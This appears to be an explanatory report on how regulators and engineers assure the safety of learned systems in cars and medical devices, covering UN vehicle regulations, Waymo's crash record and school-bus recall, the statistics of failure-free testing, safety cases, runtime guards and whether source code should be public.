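Europe, Japan and many other countries follow a 1958 UN agreement under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A country that has adopted a UN regulation accepts approvals other members grant under it. The authority often delegates the testing to a technical company, which the carmaker pays.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Germany approved the first Mercedes-Benz system under it that December. The regulation includes precise requirements for behaviour. If another car cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

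T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and T is the number of seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. The 6 stands for firm braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 allows about a third of a second before the braking takes effect.

If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 40 km/h, v is 5.6 m/s and the limit is about 0.8 seconds, so the automated car must avoid the collision if the gap is more than about 4.5 metres. Inspectors can test this on a track without knowing anything about the model. But covering city driving, with its cyclists, roadworks and police officers waving cars through, would take an impossible number of such rules.

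The regulation therefore adds an audit. The maker gives the authority a description of the system and its safety concept to keep. The maker can keep more sensitive material, such as detailed safety analyses, but must let the authority inspect it, for instance at the maker's offices. The inspectors check whether the maker has considered the relevant hazards, then test whether the car behaves as documented.

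A broader UN regulation would apply this approach to automated driving in general. Under the draft, an authority would work roughly as follows:

1. It audits the maker's safety management: how the company identifies hazards, controls changes to its software, and learns from incidents.
2. It examines the safety case, including whether the maker has shown that its simulations match real driving.
3. It runs its own tests on a track and on public roads.
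4. After approval, it receives reports from the maker about how the cars perform in service.

The first step matters because no authority can retest a whole driving system after every software update. If the maker's process for checking updates is sound, the authority has some reason to trust the next version. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, appeared after an update, so an auditor would want to see how Waymo decided which older features to retest.

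A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. Member countries then have six months to object to a new regulation, and this one was not in force at the start of December 2026. The working party also prepared a parallel version that lets countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States and China, adopt the technical requirements without the approval system.

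### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. The government must write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

This is a standard for behaviour, so in theory it applies equally to written rules and learned models. It is also vague, because careful drivers still have accidents, and a model may be better than people at most things but make mistakes no person would, such as driving between the cones of a closed lane. Somebody has to decide whether fewer deaths overall would excuse an error like that.

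The Act is stronger on information. Officials can demand it from the responsible company, and government inspectors can investigate what caused an incident without assigning blame. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can commit a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously hurt. Cruise did not point out to regulators that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. Under the Act, it would have had a clear legal duty to do so.

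Little of this applies yet. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under separate permits.

### What NHTSA could see in the school-bus case

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. Much of the later evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record cars passing illegally. By early December the district had counted about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including at least five after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem.

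The crash-reporting order was of little use because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. NHTSA could see the cars' behaviour in the videos, and it could send Waymo written questions about each incident and each software version. Waymo then recalled its cars and described the fault in general terms.

The recall report gives no cause, so nobody can tell from the public file how many other situations might lead the software to make the same choice, or whether the fix would hold.

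The regulator still saw enough to establish that a defect existed, which is all the law requires for a recall. A safety case filed in advance might have included a claim that the cars stop for school buses, along with the tests supporting it. Officials could then have asked whether Waymo had repeated those tests after its August update.

### What stands in for the model's workings

| System | What the regulator examines before use | What it learns afterwards | What it can easily miss |
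|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, most AI devices | The maker's test results on patients, with a description of the model and data | Incident reports and recalls | Poor results at hospitals unlike the test sites |
| NHTSA | Nothing about ability to drive | Crash reports, complaints and the company's answers | Faults that have not yet caused a reported incident |
| Draft UN regulation | Safety management, the safety case and the authority's own tests | The maker's reports on cars in service | Hazards that the maker's argument leaves out |
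| Britain's 2024 Act | Whether the car meets the safety principles | Information the company must supply, and inspectors' findings | Not yet clear, since the detailed rules are unfinished |

The FDA judges a sample of the model's answers instead of its workings, while the UN draft relies more on the maker's reasoning and organisation. Part of the difference comes from the task. A model that reads X-rays is right or wrong about each image, and its answer doesn't change the next one, so a maker can collect a few thousand images, have specialists label them and calculate an error rate. A driving model changes its later inputs whenever it steers or brakes, so recorded footage can't fully show how it would have performed. Regulators also need simulations and road tests, and an argument for why those tests are enough.

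Medical and road regulators could each adopt a method from the other. Road authorities could ask for error rates under separate conditions, such as pedestrians at night, as the FDA asks for results by patient group. The FDA could audit how a company decides that an update is safe, which would make the change plans it approves in advance more trustworthy.

American road regulators depend almost entirely on noticing failures, which works better for cars than it would for medicine. When a taxi drives past a school bus, a camera may record it and a parent may complain. When a model misses a case of sepsis, the patient may seem to have died of a severe infection. The Michigan researchers had to go through thousands of hospital stays to find the cases that Epic's model had missed. The main reason for caution about the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale is that it would make patients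 more dependent on monitoring in a field where failures are unusually easy to overlook.

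## What counts as adequate assurance without full understanding?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers had to work without full understanding long before learned models. In the late 1980s, the Airbus A320 made airliners dependent on flight-control software. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the aircraft, but Brian Perry, who led avionics there, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. NASA's *Design for Validation* cites his admission as one sign that the industry had moved too early.

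Someone who can't understand how a system works can still run it and count the failures. Testing this way works well for common failures, but the failures that matter most in life-critical systems are rare.

### What a clean record can show

The calculation for a medical device tested on 300 patients works for any number of independent trials, n. A tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is no higher than the value that makes a clean record only 5% likely:

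(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To support a claimed failure rate of p, a tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 demands on an emergency shutdown system | 30,000 demands | Days or weeks, if each test takes seconds |
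| 1 death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | About 14 years for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
| 1 failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the cars would then need some 470 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% is harder. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study, because people report about 70 for every death. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's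 injury rate was no worse than the human rate.

On a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that Kalra and Paddock had assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. But a company can put that many cars on the road only by selling them or carrying passengers in them, so the public would be taking part in the test.

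Aviation's target is even harder to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy day and night would wait more than a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

The target may sound absurdly strict, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend it. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure during 30 years of service, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run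 for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the system will get through another ten-hour flight without failing is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. A passenger would want far better odds. The chance that the system will last another 1,000 hours is only 50%.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so a program improves as testing continues, but more and more slowly, because they soon find the faults that appear often. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

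Confidence in the developer's methods can fill only part of the gap. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced n successful products and no failures, someone with no prior opinion of it should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 6/7 after five successes. Aviation's learning assurance depends heavily on the quality of the process, but no maker of learned flight software has a long enough record to justify much more confidence than that.

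### The driverless record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the company's strongest evidence concerns injuries. Its taxis had roughly three crashes involving a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

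| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo taxi from behind fell least, probably because Waymo can't control the other driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's taxis ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

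Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), so their study is also an outside check on Waymo. They read the reports that companies filed with the government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

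Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in crashes with injuries. Part of the difference is that IIHS included crashes without injuries. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The adjustment is reasonable, but a change this large shows how much the result depends on the comparison chosen. Even IIHS had to take the mileage from Waymo, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

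Empty taxis complicate the comparison too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. An empty taxi that hits a wall has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside. This may exaggerate the fall in single-vehicle injuries, but it can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

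There is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than average drivers on the same streets, but much weaker evidence that they kill fewer. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million driverless miles Waymo drove during their study period. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with as many as six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's comparison also uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it can't show whether the taxis are safe on freeways, where they repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

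### Why an update weakens old evidence

Waymo kept changing its software over the 271.3 million miles, so the total is not the record of a single version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. They see running the new version for a long time as the only way to become confident that it has not. Applied strictly, this reasoning resets the count of failure-free miles to zero after every update.

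A small change to written code doesn't require a whole new audit, because an auditor can compare the two versions line by line, see which parts the change could affect, and keep most of the earlier evidence for the rest. Retraining a network can change nearly every weight, so an auditor can't tell from the weights which behaviour has stayed the same. Developers can rerun old tests on the new model, but those tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

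Waymo's fleet now drives enough to rebuild some safety evidence quickly after a software update. Quartz (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles in March, so it drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. At its average rate, Waymo would expect about 34 injury crashes in 50 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the company would notice within a quarter. A 20% increase, to about 40 crashes, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Three months without a fatal crash would rule out only a fatal crash rate above six per 100 million miles.

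Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough before each release, using internal approval rules and a safety case. It later uses its crash record to check whether those methods work, but doesn't claim that the record shows a new version to be safe enough.

### A safety case for one learned component

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car can stop in time". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a braking test. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

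The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, and each produces one part of the argument. The example component, taken from *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), is a neural network that detects obstacles for a car that parks itself after the driver has left. The car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. The numbers in the example are invented.

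| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The main danger from the detector is a missed pedestrian | Analysis of how the car could hurt someone | The analysts may have overlooked a danger |
| Requirements | At 10 km/h, the car can stop if the detector finds everyone in its path within 4 metres in half a second | Braking calculations and tests | Someone may step out from behind a pillar 1 metre away |
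| Data | The training and test images represent the car parks where the car will operate | Counts of images by lighting, weather and type of person | Nobody may have thought to include a person lying down |
| Training | The developers chose and trained the model competently | Records of the designs they compared and why they chose this one | A competent process can still produce a bad model |
| Verification | The trained model meets the requirement | 3,000 encounters, unseen by the developers, with no misses | The true rate could still be 1 miss per 1,000 encounters |
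| Deployment | The model works as well in the car as it did in testing | Tests with the car's own camera and computer | The lens may get dirty or scratched |

An auditor can examine every row without being able to interpret the model's weights. The requirements row, for instance, can be checked with simple physics. At 10 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in half a second and then needs about 1 metre to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s².

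The result in the verification row is less impressive given how often people will use the system. In a busy car park with 200 encounters a day, one miss per 1,000 means a missed pedestrian every five days. Most of those people would step out of the way, but the maker could not honestly call the detector safe enough by itself.

Doubts also add up. If each of the six rows deserves 95% confidence and the argument needs all of them, the whole argument might deserve as little as 70%. Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher in London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, want makers to write down every such doubt and how they resolved it. They call these doubts "defeaters". An auditor can then challenge that list instead of guessing what worried the maker.

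Without that discipline, a safety case can become paperwork to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. An outsider could have quickly discovered the unresolved hazards by asking to see the list of them.

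Lee and colleagues see three further difficulties with modern AI. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers know what a system can do and how it can fail, but developers often discover what a general-purpose model can do only after training it. There may be no agreed correct answers to test it against. Another company may supply the model and change it without notice, so the system in use is no longer the one the safety case describes. A parking detector largely avoids the first two problems, since it has one task and a pedestrian is either there or not. The third affects any product that its maker changes after approval.

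In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that partial understanding is acceptable only under six conditions, using an AI-assisted update to an insulin-delivery system as one example. The maker must state the limits of what it understands and the assumptions it relies on, let others inspect the evidence, name who is responsible, list what remains unknown, ensure that people can act on the information, and keep all of this up to date. Dykstra also suggests measuring how long it takes to withdraw a claim after a change has undermined it. Auditing this delay would be useful, because if a product is updated monthly and its safety case takes six months to catch up, the safety case always describes an old version.

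### A guard that engineers can prove correct

The parking car needs a safeguard for when its detector misses a pedestrian. Engineers have built runtime guards for unreliable controllers for decades, often using a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple one is ready to carry out a manoeuvre that engineers trust. A switch gives the simple controller control before it is too late for that manoeuvre to work.

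The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Take a guard that checks the distance d to a stationary obstacle every T seconds. The car is travelling at speed v. Until the next check, the model might do the worst possible thing and accelerate at A, the most the engine allows. After that, the guard can brake at b. The car is safe until the next check if

d > vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / 2b.

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. If the inequality fails, the guard brakes immediately.

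At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with checks every tenth of a second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and braking at 7 m/s², the limit is 18.2 metres. The proof that this works is short. If there is enough room at one check, the car can still stop at the next, whatever the model does in between. If there isn't enough room, the guard brakes, and the previous check guarantees that the car can still stop in time. So a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle. A computer can check this proof, which doesn't refer to the model's weights.

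But the proof covers only the situation the formula describes. On a wet road the car might brake at only 4 m/s². The guard would wait as long as before, and in the worst case the car would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a more fundamental problem with proofs than mistakes in the reasoning, and better mathematics can't fix it. An auditor should therefore ask where b came from before checking the algebra.

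The guard also needs the value of d. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking car has an emergency brake that acts only when the neural network detects an obstacle nearby, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the brake won't act. They propose a score that the car computes continuously from the light, the weather, its speed and other conditions, and that falls when the network is less likely to be right. This could make the car slow down in fog, but it would not help much with a pedestrian the network misses in good light. An ultrasonic sensor that stops the car for any solid object would be a better guard, because it doesn't need to recognise the object. This is practical at 10 km/h, but such sensors can't detect obstacles far enough ahead at motorway speed.

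Guards also need a safe action to fall back on, and some systems have a much better one than others.

| System | Simple fallback | Why it may not stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-parking car | Stop | It blocks the car park |
| Driverless taxi on a freeway | Stop in its lane | Another vehicle may hit it within seconds |
| Automated insulin pump | Stop adjusting and deliver a preset dose | The dose may be wrong after a meal or exercise |
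| Pacemaker | Pace the heart at a fixed rate | The patient may feel faint when active |
| Airliner | Give the pilots simpler, more direct controls | They may be unprepared, and they still have to land |

openpilot's safety code relies on a driver to take over, which a driverless taxi can't do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed, and some blocked other traffic. Each taxi was being cautious, but dozens of cautious taxis can obstruct a fire engine.

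An aircraft can't stop, but a simple manoeuvre may still protect it from one particular danger. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up, which has saved several pilots' lives. It gets the height of the ground from a stored map, so it doesn't need to recognise anything in an image. Nothing this simple exists for avoiding other aircraft, because the safe direction depends on what the other pilot does.

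### Relying on the design instead of the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for guarding complex components with simpler ones, some of which engineers can understand almost completely. Developers can try to make a learned model itself trustworthy through better data, training and tests. For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to assume that nobody will understand the model well enough, and to design the system so that its safety depends on the model as little as possible.

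Regulators already limit how much they rely on ordinary software in some cases. According to Littlewood and Strigini, draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry said that nobody should assume critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If a reactor needs greater reliability, the designers must add a separate safety mechanism.

Simply multiplying the failure rates of a model and its guard is a mistake when both tend to fail in the same situations. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this in 2012. It works only if the guard is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service. Let m be the probability that the model fails when it faces a dangerous situation, and let q be the probability that the guard is not perfect. If the guard is perfect, the system is safe. If it isn't, assume the worst, which is that it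 fails every time the model does. The chance of an accident in a dangerous situation is then at most

m × q.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that when a guard backs up a model, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the accident rate by multiplying the model's failure rate by the chance that the guard is flawed. If the model fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations, and experts are 99% sure that the guard is perfect, the limit is one accident in 100,000 such situations. Testers can establish the model's failure rate with about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas establishing the limit to the same standard by testing the whole system would take 300,000.

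It is unclear whether "99% sure" means anything. Experts who have read a short program, checked a proof and questioned every assumption might reasonably say they are 99% sure it will make no mistakes, though the remaining 1% would have to include the chance that the road is wetter than the proof allows. Nobody could say the same of a neural network with millions of weights, which will certainly make some mistakes. This is a strong reason to let outsiders read a guard's code, since every reader who looks for a fault and finds none gives more reason to believe that q is small.

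Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a self-driving car's guard usually needs a learned model of its own. They suggest using several different sensors and models, and dividing the operating conditions into small situations, each with its own checks. These measures make the system less dependent on any one model, but they don't produce a guard that might be perfect. For city driving, safety still depends partly on a model that people can judge only by testing.

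### Medicines that nobody could explain

Some philosophers think a model that performs well enough in tests doesn't also need an explanation. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London thinks patients need good evidence that a treatment works, which doctors had for both drugs.

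London also warns that a plausible explanation can do harm. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The reason was convincing, because irregular beats after a heart attack often come before sudden death. When researchers later ran a randomised trial, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

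Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) offer a more general account called computational reliabilism. It builds on Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person can justifiably believe what they see without knowing how the eye works. Durán and Formanek argue that people can likewise trust a computer's results if they have good evidence that it is reliable, such as tests, expert judgement and a history of success.

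A long-standing philosophical objection to Goldman's theory also applies to self-driving cars. Any process belongs to many categories, and its reliability depends on which one we choose. Waymo's taxis are reliable on city streets but less so among the cones of a closed freeway lane. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that usually requires some idea of how the system works.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes black-box models on different grounds. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she agrees that explanations of such models are often useless. A simple explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows when. Rudin proposes building readable models from the start, and she maintains that with well-organised data they are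 usually about as accurate as black-box ones.

She has helped build some. One, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. A doctor adds up points for a few features of the patient's brain waves and medical history. Zero points means a risk of about 5%, and three points about 50%. The model learned its features and points from data, but a doctor can calculate the score without a computer and see at once if somebody has entered a wrong value.

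The best evidence for Rudin's side comes from a 1990s project that predicted deaths from pneumonia to help decide which patients could safely go home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A model that sent them home could have killed them. The team decided not to use the neural network, since it had probably learned the same thing and nobody could check. Testing on more of the same hospital records would have made the mistake look correct.

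London could correctly reply that the test was at fault, and that a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would have revealed the problem. But some patients might have died in that trial, whereas reading the model put no patients at risk.

Even the parking example contains a readable model. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulations to learn rules for when the car is within its safe limits. For one set of conditions, one of their published rules excludes any speed above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h unless the rain is extremely heavy. Anyone reading the two rules can see that they contradict each other.

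Rudin's case is weakest for camera images. She and her colleagues have designed networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with similar parts of known examples. A person can see which parts the network compared, but the network still calculates the resemblance with weights that nobody can read.

The 3/n rule shows a weakness in London's comparison with medicines. A trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a fatal reaction shows that such reactions affect at most about one patient in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable for a sick person whom the drug could help. Flight control needs a failure rate far lower than any trial can measure, so engineers must supplement a good record with reasons based on how the system works. Companies also keep retraining their models, whereas a drug remains the same chemical.

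Whether people need an explanation depends on how rare the failure must be and what they want to do. A hospital choosing between two ways of reading X-rays can compare their error rates. But an engineer who must prevent failures that no test will reveal needs to understand at least part of the system, and a readable guard is often the most practical place to start.

### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

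People use "double standard" for two different complaints, one of which is about safety. Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, objects in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, more people will die if we keep them off the road until they are perfect.

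That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that the average driver is the right standard. The average includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the human rate would be about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive roughly 470 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matches that rate. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is closer to this stricter one. The stricter standard seems fair for a company that sells a product, since nobody would license a human driver because some others are drunk.

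The other complaint is about explanation. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people ask more of algorithms than they ask of each other. They say that people accept reasons from judges and doctors without examining their brains, and that the same kind of reasons should be enough from a machine. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that some situations justify asking more of algorithms, and they apply this argument to automated transport.

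Dykstra gives several practical reasons for treating software differently from human experts. Experts can lose their licences or be taken to court, so they are already accountable for their decisions. Software can make decisions faster than anyone can review them. Outsiders can manipulate it in ways that would not work on a person. People often admit when they are unsure, while current AI systems sound much the same whether they are right or wrong.

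Each of these calls for something a maker can supply without explaining every weight: a named person who is responsible, limits on how much the software may do before somebody checks it, tests against manipulation, and a measure of confidence that falls when the model is likely to be wrong. For example, an auditor can test whether a driving system slows down in fog, as a human driver does without being able to explain how vision works.

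## Must the code be public, or is confidential inspection enough?

Outsiders can find serious faults without making anything public, as Michael Barr's team did with Toyota's software in a guarded room. But a driver who hears only the inspectors' conclusion can't tell how hard they looked or whether the maker showed them everything.

| Arrangement | Who can look | For how long | What they may publish | What a user gains |
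|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Anyone | As long as copies exist | Anything they find | A chance that somebody independent has read it |
| Public code, weights and data | Anyone with enough computing power | As long as copies exist | Anything the licence allows | Independent tests of the model and its training data |
| Inspection by a regulator or accredited body | Officials or approved assessors | Usually before sale and after major changes | Often only a certificate or summary | Somebody with the power to refuse a bad product |
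| Access ordered by a court | Experts for the two sides | Until the case ends | Whatever the judge allows | Possible compensation, and evidence that may come out at trial |

Nobody is required to read public code, and the Heartbleed security flaw sat in OpenSSL's public code for two years before it was reported. An official inspector is required to examine the code but may do it badly. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified the manufacturer's quality system and visited its premises eight times in ten years, but it announced every visit in advance and never had the implants tested.

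Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. Europe's accredited assessors of medical devices, called notified bodies, are closer to external auditors, because the maker chooses and pays them. The EU's law on large online platforms has two safeguards worth copying. A platform can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row, and outside researchers can get access to look for problems that regulators haven't considered.

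Courts can also keep documents confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes European "confidentiality rings", in which a judge lets only a small group see sensitive documents. But a lawsuit normally comes after somebody has been hurt, and many American patients with implants can't sue.

A new EU directive on product liability will give claimants more help in cases about products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, which could apply to an unreadable model.

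### The makers' reasons for secrecy

Medtronic refused to show Karen Sandler her defibrillator's code. In a statement quoted in MassDevice's *Medical device security*, the company said its software was so specialised to its own hardware that a patient was unlikely to see value in viewing it. This is a poor reason for secrecy, because if the code is of little use away from Medtronic's hardware, rivals can't do much with it, although they might learn something about Medtronic's methods.

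Confidential inspection largely resolves the concern about trade secrets. Nevada's gambling regulator requires slot machine makers to submit source code for examination, and companies still compete to make the machines. Publication is riskier, especially for model weights, which rivals could copy. A short program that limits steering or an insulin dose is worth much less to a competitor.

Published code can help attackers, as makers also argue, but people have found ways to attack devices without it. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security analyst with diabetes, hacked his own Medtronic insulin pump, and he accused the company of ignoring his warnings. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers without the source code, and took them to an investment firm that bet against St. Jude's shares. The next year the FDA approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers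 in the United States, and patients had to visit a clinic to receive it.

If a maker publishes a pacemaker's old code all at once, attackers may find a flaw within days, while patients wait months for the clinic visit needed to install the fix. The maker should let inspectors read the code privately and repair what they find before publishing it.

The security objection is stronger for weights, because an attacker who has them can calculate which changes to an image will fool the model. But once the product is on sale, attackers can get at the weights even if they are unpublished. In 2019 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent broke into a Tesla's computer and studied its lane-detection network. They then made the car steer towards the oncoming lane by placing a few small stickers on the road.

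Another fear is that people will modify the software and hurt somebody. They can do this with openpilot, and comma.ai has limited means of stopping them. But a maker can let people read code without letting them install their own version, by having the device run only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. Secrecy alone doesn't prevent tampering. The patients who built their own insulin systems controlled pumps whose code was closed, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a weight that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and made the car register the driver's hands when they were off the wheel.

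Finally, companies don't want to give evidence to people who might sue them. For the public, this is a reason for disclosure. Secrecy did not protect Toyota from Bookout's lawyers, but it meant someone had to crash and sue before Barr could read the code.

These objections are weakest for the code that limits and overrides a model, which is also the code readers can check best. Makers of life-critical systems should normally publish that code. They can show weights and patient records only to confidential inspectors, provided the inspectors are free to publish what they tested, what they could not see and, once a deadline for repairs has passed, what they found.

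### Is published code speech or a product?

Publishing code can also be a way to avoid liability. In October 2016 NHTSA asked comma.ai about the safety of a driver-assistance kit the company planned to sell. Its founder, George Hotz, cancelled the kit, and about a month later the company released openpilot's code for free. IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* asked lawyers who would be responsible if a car running the software crashed. Most thought it would be the user.

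The argument for publishing openpilot's code was that code is speech, not a product. American courts had extended free-speech protection to source code in the 1990s. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared code to a set of instructions, which people generally have a constitutional right to publish even if following them is dangerous. Lawrence Rosen, who specialises in open source, agreed that openpilot's code was not a product. A disclaimer in the licence also put the risk on whoever downloaded the code.

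Other lawyers saw gaps in this defence. Heather Meeker pointed out that nobody can use a contract to escape product liability for personal injury, and that giving something away does not always prevent liability. A person who hands out free lightbulbs that explode could be liable. She thought a developer who only published code would probably be safe, but one who sold a product containing it might not be. Michael Overly noted that a disclaimer binds only the people who accept the licence. A pedestrian hit by the car has not accepted it and could sue for negligence.

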